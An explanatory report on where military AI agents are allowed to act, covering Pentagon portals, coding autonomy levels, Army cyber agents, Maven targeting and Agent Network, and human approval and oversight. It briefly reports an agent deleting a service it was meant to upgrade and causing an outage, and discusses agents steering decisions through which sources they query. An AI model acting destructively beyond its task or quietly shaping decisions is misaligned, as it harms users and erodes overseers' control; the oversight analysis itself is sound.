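# Where and why AI agents that take actions are restricted in targeting, command and other high-stakes decisions

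## The difference between an AI that advises and an agent that acts

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model plans a task and carries out the steps itself, using software tools, accounts or equipment that people have connected to it. Armed forces and other large organisations now use agents widely for office and staff work. Officially, they keep agents out of a smaller group of decisions, such as selecting targets, ordering strikes and commanding forces. These are high-stakes operational decisions, meaning decisions in a live operation where an error could kill people, escalate a conflict or disable an essential service such as a power grid.

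Restrictions usually distinguish between advising and acting, and the difference is clear enough at the extremes. A model that only writes text in a chat window is advising, but the same model can act if it is given access to a transport system and can dispatch trucks. Many of the systems that armed forces now want fall between these extremes, where it is harder to tell which parts of their work count as action.

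### Generative systems and agents

A generative system, such as a chatbot, produces text, images or options for a person to use, and changes nothing else itself. Most chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most current AI agents use the same kind of model, but connect it to tools, memory and a control loop so that the agent can plan and carry out steps towards a goal. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, an article from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, gives the example of a holiday in Italy. A generative tool suggests the best time to visit, while an agent books the flights, reserves the hotel and adjusts the itinerary.

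The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a sharper test in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The notice describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools, and it covers only systems that can change "external state", meaning they can make persistent changes outside themselves. It excludes chatbots and systems that look up documents before answering, unless someone has set them up to act autonomously. On this view, one can apply the test by checking, after a system has run, whether anything outside it has changed.

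*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, found no standard definition of the term. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares definitions from leading technology and consulting firms and finds that autonomy is the only feature they share, though the firms disagree about what it means. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, but McKinsey appears to count them as rudimentary agents. This is a practical problem for a defence ministry, because a vendor can satisfy a contract for "agentic capabilities" with little more than a chatbot, or with a system that has more freedom than the buyer realises.

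Some writers also distinguish "AI agents" from "agentic AI". *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a task and delegate parts of it. Coordination makes a system harder to follow, but it does not determine what the system is allowed to do. A single agent authorised to move trucks can do more damage than ten that only summarise reports.

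### The loop and its parts

An agent works in a cycle. It receives a goal, often a sentence or two of ordinary language that doesn't specify a method. The model breaks the goal into steps and picks the first. It then makes a tool call, which means it outputs the name of a tool and the values the tool needs, such as a vehicle number and a date, instead of prose for the user. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which may be a table, a photograph or an error message. The model uses the result to keep or revise its plan, then makes the next call. The cycle repeats until the model judges the goal complete, the software reaches a limit on time or steps, or the agent needs a person's approval to continue.

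An agent can get a single tool call wrong in several ways. In one set of tests that Lassiter and Bent describe, a response is correct only if the agent picked all the right tools and filled in all the right values, or rightly made no call. In a long task, each result also shapes the next step, so an early misreading can affect everything after it.

*Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a paper on language models in social science, compares this cycle with the "OODA loop" of the American military strategist John Boyd: observe, orient, decide, act, and then observe the result. A plain language model takes part only in the "act" phase, by producing text when someone prompts it, while an agent repeats the whole loop.

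*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) breaks a typical agent into parts. The *model* interprets, reasons and chooses the next step. The *orchestrator* is the control loop software that calls the model repeatedly, splits up tasks and hands them on; without it the model would answer once and stop. *Memory* holds the working notes of the current session, whatever the system retains from earlier sessions, and the document collections it draws on. Memory lets an agent follow a campaign for weeks and across shift changes, but it also means the agent can behave differently in its third week even though nobody has changed the software.

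*Tools* are functions that the model can call, such as a search engine, an email account, a radar or another command system. They let the agent do more than produce text. *Delegated agents* are further instances to which the orchestrator assigns parts of a job. In one planning system that Richard and colleagues imagine, one agent works out supplies, another models strike options and a third considers what intelligence to collect, while the orchestrator combines their answers into a plan. The agents often exchange ordinary language rather than structured data, so one agent uses another's summary as evidence.

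*Permissions* determine which data, tools and commands an agent is technically able to use. A model may misread an officer's instruction not to send orders, but if the agent has no permission to send them, any attempt to send one fails whatever the model outputs. The same database tool can come with permission to read records or to change them, so an engineer can turn an AI that advises into an agent that acts by altering that setting alone. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written jointly by cyber agencies of five allied countries, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk". Richard and colleagues write that an agent in a military staff exercises whatever authority its tools enable, even where no commander has explicitly granted it.

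### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system may collect data with no human help and still leave every action to a person.

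On this scheme, "advises" and "acts" are the ends of a range. *Beyond Static Responses* illustrates the range with email. At the low end, a model classifies or summarises a message when the user asks. Further along, it remembers the user's preferences, flags messages and drafts replies. A full agent monitors the inbox, resolves calendar clashes and starts follow-ups without being asked. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes a similar scale for chemistry laboratory systems. It starts with a system that proposes a procedure for a human to carry out, then moves to one that can run software but not equipment, and then to one whose procedures control equipment while a human authorises the key steps. To rank high on that scale, a system must show that it has authority to act, responds to feedback, recovers from failure and works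 within constraints, however good the plans it generates.

Armed forces have used the term decision-support system for software that gathers, ranks or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, place its contribution in the first three phases of Boyd's loop, where it turns raw intelligence into a coherent picture, then generates and ranks courses of action. Such a system may contain agents, since the label describes only who makes the final choice, not what the software did beforehand. The person's job also changes when the machine takes over the earlier stages. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An officer who once read forty reports and now reads one ranked list is doing different work, even with the same authority.

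### Moving a convoy

Suppose a staff officer has to get thirty trucks of fuel from a depot to a brigade by dawn, and asks an AI for help. The U.S. Army's *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge*, an article about the Army's new command software, calls logistics a lower-risk environment for building trust in AI decision support, because its decisions concern readiness and resupply rather than lethal action. But a convoy that takes the wrong road in wartime can still lose its crews.

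A generative system returns a document. For example, an officer types in the number of trucks, the distance and the deadline, and the system drafts a movement order, perhaps with two routes and a list of things to check. The model has only what the officer typed and what it learned in training. If engineers closed a bridge that morning, the draft may read well and still send the convoy over it. The officer has to find the facts, judge the draft and enter the order in the transport system by hand, so a bad answer does harm only if a person adopts it.

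An agent that can query databases, but not change them, does more of the job. It plans to check the state of the trucks, the roads, the weather and enemy activity. The maintenance records show six trucks out of service, so it revises the plan and looks for spares in a neighbouring unit. It drops the shorter route because the road database shows the closed bridge. It might also call a specialised forecasting program, such as the machine-learning model in the U.S. Army's *Sustainment Proactivity*, which predicts convoy failures. The model's developer demonstrated it on synthetic data. After a dozen calls, the agent gives the officer two options, with times, risks and the records behind them. The agent has acquired and analysed the information and narrowed the choice, but the officer still makes that choice and carries it out.

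With permission to write to the transport system, the agent can issue the orders itself. It reserves the fuel, assigns drivers, takes the neighbouring unit's spare trucks and sends the route to the vehicles. When a report of fighting near the road arrives at two in the morning, it can turn the convoy round before the officer has opened the message. This speed is a large part of the attraction, but mistakes take effect just as quickly. An out-of-date maintenance record can leave a driver in a broken truck, and a neighbouring unit that needed its spare trucks finds out only after they have gone.

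Organisations have two common ways of keeping a person involved at this point. With a human *in the loop*, an authorised person must approve each action, so the agent drafts the order and waits at a human approval step. With a human *on the loop*, the agent sends the order while the officer watches and can intervene. One system can use both. For example, the officer might be in the loop for the departure at midnight and on the loop by two, when the agent can order detours without approval.

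### Command, control and the targeting chain

Moving a convoy is a small piece of command and control, the exercise of a commander's authority over forces through people, procedures and equipment. Richard and colleagues define command as setting the intent and the starting conditions, and control as modifying those conditions as events unfold. Deciding that the brigade must have fuel by dawn is command. An agent that then orders a detour round a bridge is exercising control, whether or not anyone thinks of it as part of the chain of command. The US military definition that Richard and colleagues adopt does not specify who or what performs each function, so an observer can record that a machine has taken over a function without first settling whether doctrine permits it.

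The targeting chain, which soldiers often call the "kill chain", is the sequence of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The four stages of automation fit these steps fairly well. Sensors acquire information, analysts or software interpret it, someone decides whether to attack and with what, and a crew or a weapon carries out the attack. The assessment afterwards provides new information for the first stage.

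Software can assist at one stage without taking part in the others. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader* (2025) describes an event the US Air Force held in Las Vegas to design small AI services that help operators to "match effectors", which means pairing a target with a weapon or other means of acting on it. A service that proposes such pairings belongs to the third stage. If it could also transmit the order to fire, it would belong to the fourth. The comparison with logistics does not hold at that stage, because a missile strike cannot be reversed the way a convoy can be turned round.

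### Options that rest on actions

Some agents do more than read databases but stop short of issuing orders, and describing them as advisers can hide the fact that they act. Suppose the convoy agent finds that the latest report on the second bridge is two days old. It cannot move trucks, but it has permission to task sensors, so it sends a reconnaissance drone to look. The officer receives two options, as before. Yet by NIST's test the agent has acted, because it changed something outside itself when it sent the drone to the bridge. Another unit may have lost its view of a road, and an enemy who notices the drone may guess where the convoy is going.

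An agent that consults one database and ignores another influences the decision without changing the outside world, so it counts as only an adviser under NIST's test. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades agents by the role left to the user, treats judging which data sources are more reliable as an action in itself. At the lowest grade, which the paper considers well suited to high-stakes expert work, an agent makes that judgement only when the user explicitly asks it to.

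Richard and colleagues develop the point with a hypothetical naval task group. An agent maintains the common operating picture, the shared view of who is where, using ship radar, aircraft, submarine acoustic sensors and allied reports. It queries whichever platforms it expects to fill the gaps best. The agent decides both where the gaps are and where to look, so it does not search for information to fill a gap it fails to recognise. Richard and colleagues conclude that choosing sources gives the agent decision rights, because the choice determines what information a commander has to reason with. They add that this can happen without the organisation explicitly deciding to transfer those rights.

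Human staffs have always filtered information too, since a commander never sees every report and a junior analyst's choice of what to pass up the chain shapes the outcome. An agent's tool calls may even leave a fuller record than the analyst's habits do. That precedent does not make the agent a passive instrument, however. Richard and colleagues' naval system gathers and distributes information continuously, at machine speed and without explicit orders, so a superior has fewer natural occasions to ask why it looked in one place and not another.

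The same problem can arise in targeting. An agent told to list possible targets might send a drone over one compound and never look at the next. The first compound appears on the list with fresh imagery, and an officer picks it. A person has selected the target, as the rules require, but from a list that reflects where the agent chose to look. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025) has a system called Agent Network that is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. That description doesn't specify how much the system may do to produce those options. CSIS recommends that buyers establish whether a system generates options, routes information or executes decisions, and separately establish what it can initiate without approval. The convoy agent generates options, but it can also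 launch a drone flight without approval.

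## Where organisations let agents do the work

Pentagon staff have built hundreds of thousands of AI agents since March 2026. The examples officials give are nearly all office work, which needs far narrower permissions than dispatching trucks or launching a drone. But the US Army has also deployed agents on its live computer network, and the Pentagon is about to try using AI to handle secrets, where a mistake is harder to undo.

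### GenAI.mil and Agent Designer

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal to commercial AI models, opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

Agent Designer, a Google tool, became part of the portal on 10 March 2026. A user describes a job in ordinary language, and the tool helps clarify the request and then writes the agent. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* suggested that operators could generate after-action reports, which set out the lessons of an operation, that analysts could turn images into written memos, and that financial staff could build apps to analyse their data. Users can share an agent with their whole team. Kelly's *Gemini for Government*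 (2026) lists simpler jobs, such as drafting an award submission or breaking a large goal into a checklist. There are also eight ready-made agents, whose tasks include summarising meeting notes, building budgets and checking proposed actions against the national defense strategy, according to Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents*.

By mid-April, less than five weeks after the launch, staff had built more than 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions, an official told Breaking Defense for *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*. A session is one person using one agent once. A popular agent can have thousands of users a week and another may run only once, so the average of about eleven sessions per agent is a poor guide to typical use. The figures also suggest that use had already eased. The official put the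 current rate at about 180,000 sessions a week, while the average since the launch was more than 220,000, perhaps because people were trying the tool out in the first weeks.

Later totals are rougher. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release from about five months after the portal opened, mentions "hundreds of thousands of agents". Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, puts the number at more than half a million. Both totals include any agent that people have made or deployed at some point, so they don't show how many are still in use.

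Many of these agents may not pass NIST's test, which is whether they make lasting changes outside themselves. An agent that gathers records and drafts a report produces a document for somebody to read, much as a chatbot does. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who complained in September that other software could not call GenAI.mil and that it had no link to the official's inbox, and who added, "I can't build agents." This seems to conflict with the fact that all three million staff supposedly have Agent Designer, but the official may have meant agents that work across a person's accounts and files. If so, the portal's agents had little access to the systems where they could do much damage.

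The most popular agents automate standard staff work. They draft after-action reports and "staff estimates", which assess what an operation would require. The Pentagon expects users to review each draft before submitting it. This expectation is weaker than a human approval step because, even if the agent can't submit the report itself, a busy officer can send it on unread.

### Evidence that the tools help

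Officials often cite user numbers as a sign of success, but their numbers conflict. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September, his deputy James Mazol said that 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Unless daily use fell by two thirds over the summer, Michael was probably counting everyone who had ever logged in. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total.

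Even an accurate count would not show that the tools work well, because staff are under pressure to use them. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the research directorate, said that the department had lost good people in a resignation programme and that those who remained were "encouraged" and "pressurized" to use AI. One of the officials Vincent interviewed refuses to look at any product that staff haven't run through AI at least once. Some of the growth is surely organic, as Michael and other officials describe it, but people will use a tool their boss insists on whether or not it helps.

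Most of the evidence of benefit is anecdotes from people who run or promote the programme. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) relays claims that a user at Navy Recruiting Command built a personnel database in three months instead of several years, and that a laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency cut the drafting of contract documents "from weeks to hours". Glassman told of a short-handed team that used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress and called the result its best in five years, but he didn't say which report it was. These stories concern generative AI in general, so they are weak evidence of what agents add to a chatbot.

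Michael has also said that congressional reports that once took 200 hours of staff time now take five, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Those five hours have to cover checking as well as writing, and a long report can contain many claims to check. The Next Web noted in June that the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates or accuracy figures for GenAI.mil. Such figures may exist, since another official, Robert Malpass, praised a test team for its work on the reliability of AI workflows. Glassman doubts that "cold, hard metrics" will ever capture all the gains, and compares the problem to measuring what offices gained when word processors replaced typewriters. His point is fair for productivity but much weaker for errors, which the Pentagon could count by checking a sample of reports against their sources.

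The limits can also slow work down. The official who couldn't build agents pays for a commercial AI at home and claims to do in twenty minutes with it what takes four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and the home computer presumably holds none of the sensitive data that makes government systems cumbersome. Still, if the gap is anywhere near that large, many staff will want agents with wider permissions.

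### Moving to classified networks

The Pentagon started with unclassified work. Agent Designer's agents are authorised at Impact Level 5, the department's highest security grade for unclassified data. Michael told Bloomberg in *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that the department started with unclassified networks because most users were there, and that classified and top-secret networks would follow.

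The Pentagon has signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their technology on its classified networks. Vincent reported that by September, staff were using commercial models in Maven, the military's main system for combining intelligence and operational data. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) covers the Pentagon's plans for Agent Network.

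GenAI.mil has moved more slowly. In May an official told Federal News Network that the department was "looking to" extend the portal to classified levels (*DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). In late September Mazol still spoke of spreading frontier models across the secret and top-secret networks as a future step. So the agents that ordinary staff build for themselves had probably not reached those networks by then, although commercial models had.

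Keeping agents on unclassified networks limits which secrets they can leak, but it does less to limit the consequences of their mistakes. An impact level describes how well a system protects information. A wrong fuel figure can strand a convoy whether it appears in an unclassified staff estimate or a secret plan.

### Writing software

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, encourages teams to use AI to write code and automate development. Developers remain fully accountable for the result and must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input". It must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. Teams must also record the models they used, and may not put non-public code into AI services that the department hasn't approved.

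The instruction requires, at a minimum, that a person review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety, so it seems to allow review of less critical code to rely more on automated checks. It exempts software in research and prototype programmes until the software moves into acquisition or operational use, and organisations can apply for exceptions.

A Pentagon working group gives more practical advice in *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, which it wrote while the instruction was still a draft. The group asks teams to choose a level of autonomy for each task, so a developer might use several levels in one afternoon.

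| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give advice | Decides and acts independently |
| 1 | Draft text, code or plans | Reviews the draft and applies it by hand |
| 2 | Propose an exact change and a plan for testing it | Approves or rejects the change |
| 3 | Run commands in a confined environment | Monitors the work and can reverse it |
| 4 | Submit a change to the shared code, without merging it | Decides whether to merge it |
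| 5 | Merge and release its own changes | Monitors and deals with exceptions |

The group recommends levels 1 and 2 for most work. It advises teams that handle more sensitive data to stay at level 0 or 1 until they have tested their safeguards. It accepts up to level 4 for routine updates to the outside components a program relies on, but advises most teams against level 5.

Software suits this gradual approach unusually well because developers can keep every earlier version, test a change in an isolated environment and restore the old code if the new code fails. These safeguards help little if reviewers stop paying attention. The working group warns that human oversight becomes "compliance theater" when agents produce more than people can review.

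At least one team seems to review AI-generated code carefully. Developers at the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren Division reject about 70% of it before it reaches production, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. The code may be poor or the standards may be high, and the figure doesn't show how many faults remain in the 30% they accept. But it is more informative than a count of users because it shows how often people who checked the AI's work rejected it.

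### What the permitted tasks have in common

In most of this work a mistake does little harm, people can undo it, and somebody is supposed to check the result before it takes effect. A clumsy award submission wastes a few minutes, and a developer can discard bad code. This fits the guidance from five allied countries' cyber agencies, which advises organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks.

However, these features depend on how people use a document, not on the document itself. A staff estimate is easy to correct while it is a draft on an officer's screen. If a planner copies a wrong fuel requirement into an order, the mistake becomes hard to correct, and the planner may not know that an agent produced the number. Similarly, an agent's memo describing images might end up in a file that nobody reads or in an assessment of an enemy position, and permission to do "office work" covers both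 uses.

Agents save the most time on work that is slow to check, such as summarising many reports. A developer can run tests on a piece of code, but an officer checking a summary of forty reports may have to read many of them. The officer can quickly spot an odd sentence in the summary, but not a report the agent left out.

### Deciding what is secret

The Pentagon's next experiment, a small trial of a system that uses AI to help classify information, fits the pattern less well. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the trial in a memo on 5 October 2026, to start within six months. The Air Force developed the system, called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence and Vincent, 2026) describes the memo and the problems behind it. Hundreds of officials can make original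 classification decisions, which first establish how secret a piece of information is. They work with outdated programs, make many errors and often classify too much. They also face a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper.

If the trial succeeds, the system is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all original classification decisions. That phrase could describe a catalogue where staff look up what authorised officials have decided, or a system whose own output becomes the decision. The difference matters because the Pentagon has historically reserved these decisions for specially designated people. The memo's description of ACME as a set of "artificial intelligence-aided tools" fits either reading.

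If the system marks a secret document harmless and somebody shares it, the error is hard to undo, because correcting the label does not retrieve the information. An official can later correct the label on a harmless document marked secret, though an ally may go without useful information in the meantime. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thinks that automation could reduce human labelling errors and that most of the information isn't especially sensitive. But he also warns that AI could misclassify documents faster than people do, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from several documents that are each harmless alone. A reviewer who checks each document separately could miss that risk.

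### Agents on the Army's live network

The US Army's cyber agents depart further from the pattern. In April 2026 Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for particular jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October it had mapped out agents to fill a whole Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends military networks. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), a DefenseScoop article, reports the account of the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, that the agents first train and operate in a sandbox, a copy of the working environment cut off from the real one. People oversee and retrain them, and over time let them work inside the Army's part of the Pentagon's network.

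An agent that shuts down the wrong service on that network could cut off people who need it. In the commercial world, an Amazon agent reportedly caused a thirteen-hour outage by deleting a service it was supposed to upgrade. Engineers can often restore a system from a backup, but users still lose service in the meantime. Eubank said human operators check an agent's work in the network and retrain it before the pair moves on to the next task. So at least some of the review seems to come after the agent has acted, while the author of a staff report can read the draft before using it.

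Army officials accept this risk because they think doing without agents is riskier. They argue that adversaries already use AI against US networks and that people alone may respond too slowly. The Army is also choosing two companies, from more than 100 submissions, for Project Griffin, which is to build a larger group of agents to defend its networks. Organisations seem to let agents do office work when a mistake would do little harm, whereas the Army weighs the harm from a mistake against the harm from a slow defence.

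Eubank says that the command treats each agent like a new human operator, with basic duties and tight limits, and that none has strayed as the agents in recent commercial incidents did. The command plans to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" as the agents learn, much as an organisation gives a promising soldier more responsibility. But retraining can change how an agent behaves, so a good record in the sandbox, or on the network last month, is partly the record of an earlier version.

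## How far agents reach into targeting and command

The US military used AI to help find and strike targets in its 2026 war with Iran. Most of that AI recognises objects in images or ranks options, and a person decides whether to attack. The same software can send a fire order to an artillery unit once a person has approved it, so it already takes some actions as well as giving advice. AI agents that look for targets and propose attacks are newer, and the Pentagon has published little about what they may do without human approval.

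### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its troops, after its drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The project's best-known product, the Maven Smart System, puts intelligence on a shared map and lets staff plan strikes from it. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the number of users had doubled between January and September. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, found that the Marines had since opened accounts to authorised staff at every level. Many users probably never choose a target, since the system also covers troop records and supplies.

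According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version of Maven used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. Maven can combine drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Before it existed, an analyst might have had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, estimated that staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

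Maven is a decision-support system that uses several kinds of AI. Computer-vision models look for objects in images, another algorithm ranks ways to attack them, and large language models answer questions about the results. The language models were Anthropic's Claude models until a dispute over limits on their use led the Pentagon to start replacing them.

### From detection to fire order

Maven's role in artillery strikes is the best documented. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises, from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains how an approved order reaches the guns. The following sequence draws on both studies and the CSIS account.

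| Step | What the software does | What a person does | Advises or acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Marks possible targets in images and video | Confirms or rejects the label | Advises |
| Select | Shows the target alongside friendly forces and civilians | Decides whether it is a lawful target, and how urgent | Advises |
| Match | Ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it | Chooses one | Advises |
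| Approve | Passes the strike request up the chain of command | Approves or refuses it | Passes on the request |
| Order | Sends the target data and fire order to the unit | Fires the weapon | Acts, after approval |
| Assess | Displays new images and stores damage reports | Judges the damage | Advises |

In the first step, a model draws a yellow box around an object in a live satellite or drone feed. A person still has to confirm what the box contains. But the boxes influence where people look, and an analyst checking dozens of them has less time to spot a vehicle the model missed.

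Once the user selects a target, Maven ranks the available weapons by criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel. A planner can check these fairly easily, but it is harder to tell from the ranking whether the attack is worth making.

CSIS, working from the Pentagon's public demonstrations, writes that the user can then order the strike from the same screen, but Probasco describes software that helps a request get approval from the chain of command. Both could be right if the user in the demonstrations already had authority to order strikes, or if the demonstrations left out a step. The difference matters because at least two people consider the strike in Probasco's version, while in the demonstrations one person might do everything from selecting the target to ordering the attack.

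Maven follows whatever procedure the Army gives it, so the software alone doesn't settle this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say such systems typically let users redesign their own workflows to suit the commander and the situation. For example, a headquarters could run steps in parallel that it used to run one after another. This flexibility is useful in a war, but a unit might also use it to move or weaken an approval step without anyone changing the AI.

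After approval, Maven can send the order directly to the system that the Army and Marines use to control artillery. This counts as an action under NIST's test, which is whether the software changed anything outside itself. However, the software has very little discretion at this point. It copies a decision into the right format and delivers it, which saves time and avoids typing errors. An agent with the same connection could do more harm because it might also choose what to send.

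In the exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Most of this gain in efficiency came from joining up data and paperwork. The result doesn't show whether the smaller team made fewer mistakes, or noticed as many of them.

Some much older weapons involve people less than Maven does. Since the 1980s, the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once an operator turns that mode on. The Pentagon permits this under separate rules for autonomy in weapons, now in Directive 3000.09. Since machines may already select some targets, the case for keeping agents out of targeting has to depend on how much wider an agent's task is than shooting down incoming missiles and aircraft.

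### Planned air strikes

Air strikes that commanders plan in advance go through a slower process, the joint air tasking cycle, which takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of a day's flying. Staff nominate and rank targets, then match each one with a weapon, an aircraft, a crew and often a tanker for refuelling. The result is an order covering 24 hours of flights. A few aircraft stay on call for urgent targets, but they can't handle dozens of sudden changes.

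Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that staff have recently done most of the coordination on target lists in Excel and PowerPoint. They think AI could draft much of the paperwork and schedule aircraft much as delivery companies schedule vans, although people would still have to exercise judgment in planning each mission. No single system does this yet. They consider access to data a bigger obstacle than writing the software, because individual units keep much of the information in their own files. AI's limited role in air planning is therefore partly due to poor record-keeping, and an armed force that organizes its data better will expand that role even without changing its rules on AI.

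### Agent Network

Maven already has a tool for building agents, called Maven Agent Studio. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. In 2023, Palantir had demonstrated features it planned to build. In that demonstration, an analyst asked an AI assistant about battlefield conditions, received several courses of action and then advanced parts of the plan from the same window.

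In these examples a person starts the work, by asking a question or by giving the agent something to analyse. The Pentagon wants Agent Network, which it launched in June 2026, to start work on its own. The Department of War's launch statement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders within seconds. The Pentagon's digital and AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The project builds on software from Palantir and Lumbra, which makes tools for coordinating agents.

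The Pentagon has described the scope of Agent Network in two ways. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) called for agents to assist battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office repeats this wording on its website. In the launch statement, however, the Pentagon promises that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

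The January phrase covers the end of the targeting chain but does not specify what the agents do there. They might support decisions during an attack, for example by telling a pilot that a target has moved. They might also redirect a sensor, assign a different aircraft or transmit the order. The strategy supports a broad reading because it directs the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, but a call for experiments with agents does not authorise agents to order strikes.

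The launch statement is narrower. It rules out an agent that picks a target and attacks it with no person involved, but not one that nominates targets, ranks them, pairs them with weapons or sends an order that somebody has approved. The word "autonomously" is also ambiguous. If an agent proposes fifty targets and an officer accepts the whole list with one click, the Pentagon could still truthfully claim that the agent had not selected them autonomously.

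The promise about "every decision" can't be literally true either. To produce options within seconds, agents must decide which databases to query and which reports to leave out. The Pentagon presumably means decisions about using force, and it would have helped to specify that. The statement also describes how the system works now, so it doesn't prevent the Pentagon from giving a later version more authority.

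The two descriptions are compatible if a person selects the target and agents then help carry out the attack. David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, says in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Agent Network, as the Pentagon describes it, supports it. But his distinction is hard to apply to an agent that determines which threats a commander hears about.

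It is also unclear how well the agents work. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, the former SAP chief executive Vishal Sikka argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text, so it will make things up when a task needs more. This objection is weaker for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can hand a difficult calculation to an ordinary program. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, has watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He worries more about a confident agent that keeps no log and has nobody responsible for its decisions.

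Agent Network was probably still unfinished when it launched in June. Under the January strategy, each main project had six months to show something to its first users, and a June launch fits that deadline. The Pentagon has also promised to test Agent Network "throughout development and fielding", which suggests that some development was still to come.

### Planning campaigns

Agents have also entered campaign planning, the work of deciding how a series of operations should achieve a larger goal. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a contract for a planning system called Thunderforge. Scale AI's partners are Microsoft, which supplies a language model, and Anduril, whose Lattice software combines data from drones and other sensors. Defense One (2025) reported that the system would help US commands in the Pacific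 and Europe develop campaigns and allocate resources across a whole region.

Thunderforge's agents have two jobs, criticising war plans and refining them. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which quotes a report in IEEE Spectrum, describes several agents that criticise a plan from the viewpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners have neglected. According to MeriTalk, agents will also simulate scenarios and refine proposed courses of action. Criticism seems safer, since planners can ignore a bad objection and keep the plan they wrote. When agents refine the plan, staff have to work out what changed and whether the simulation behind it was based on sensible assumptions about the enemy.

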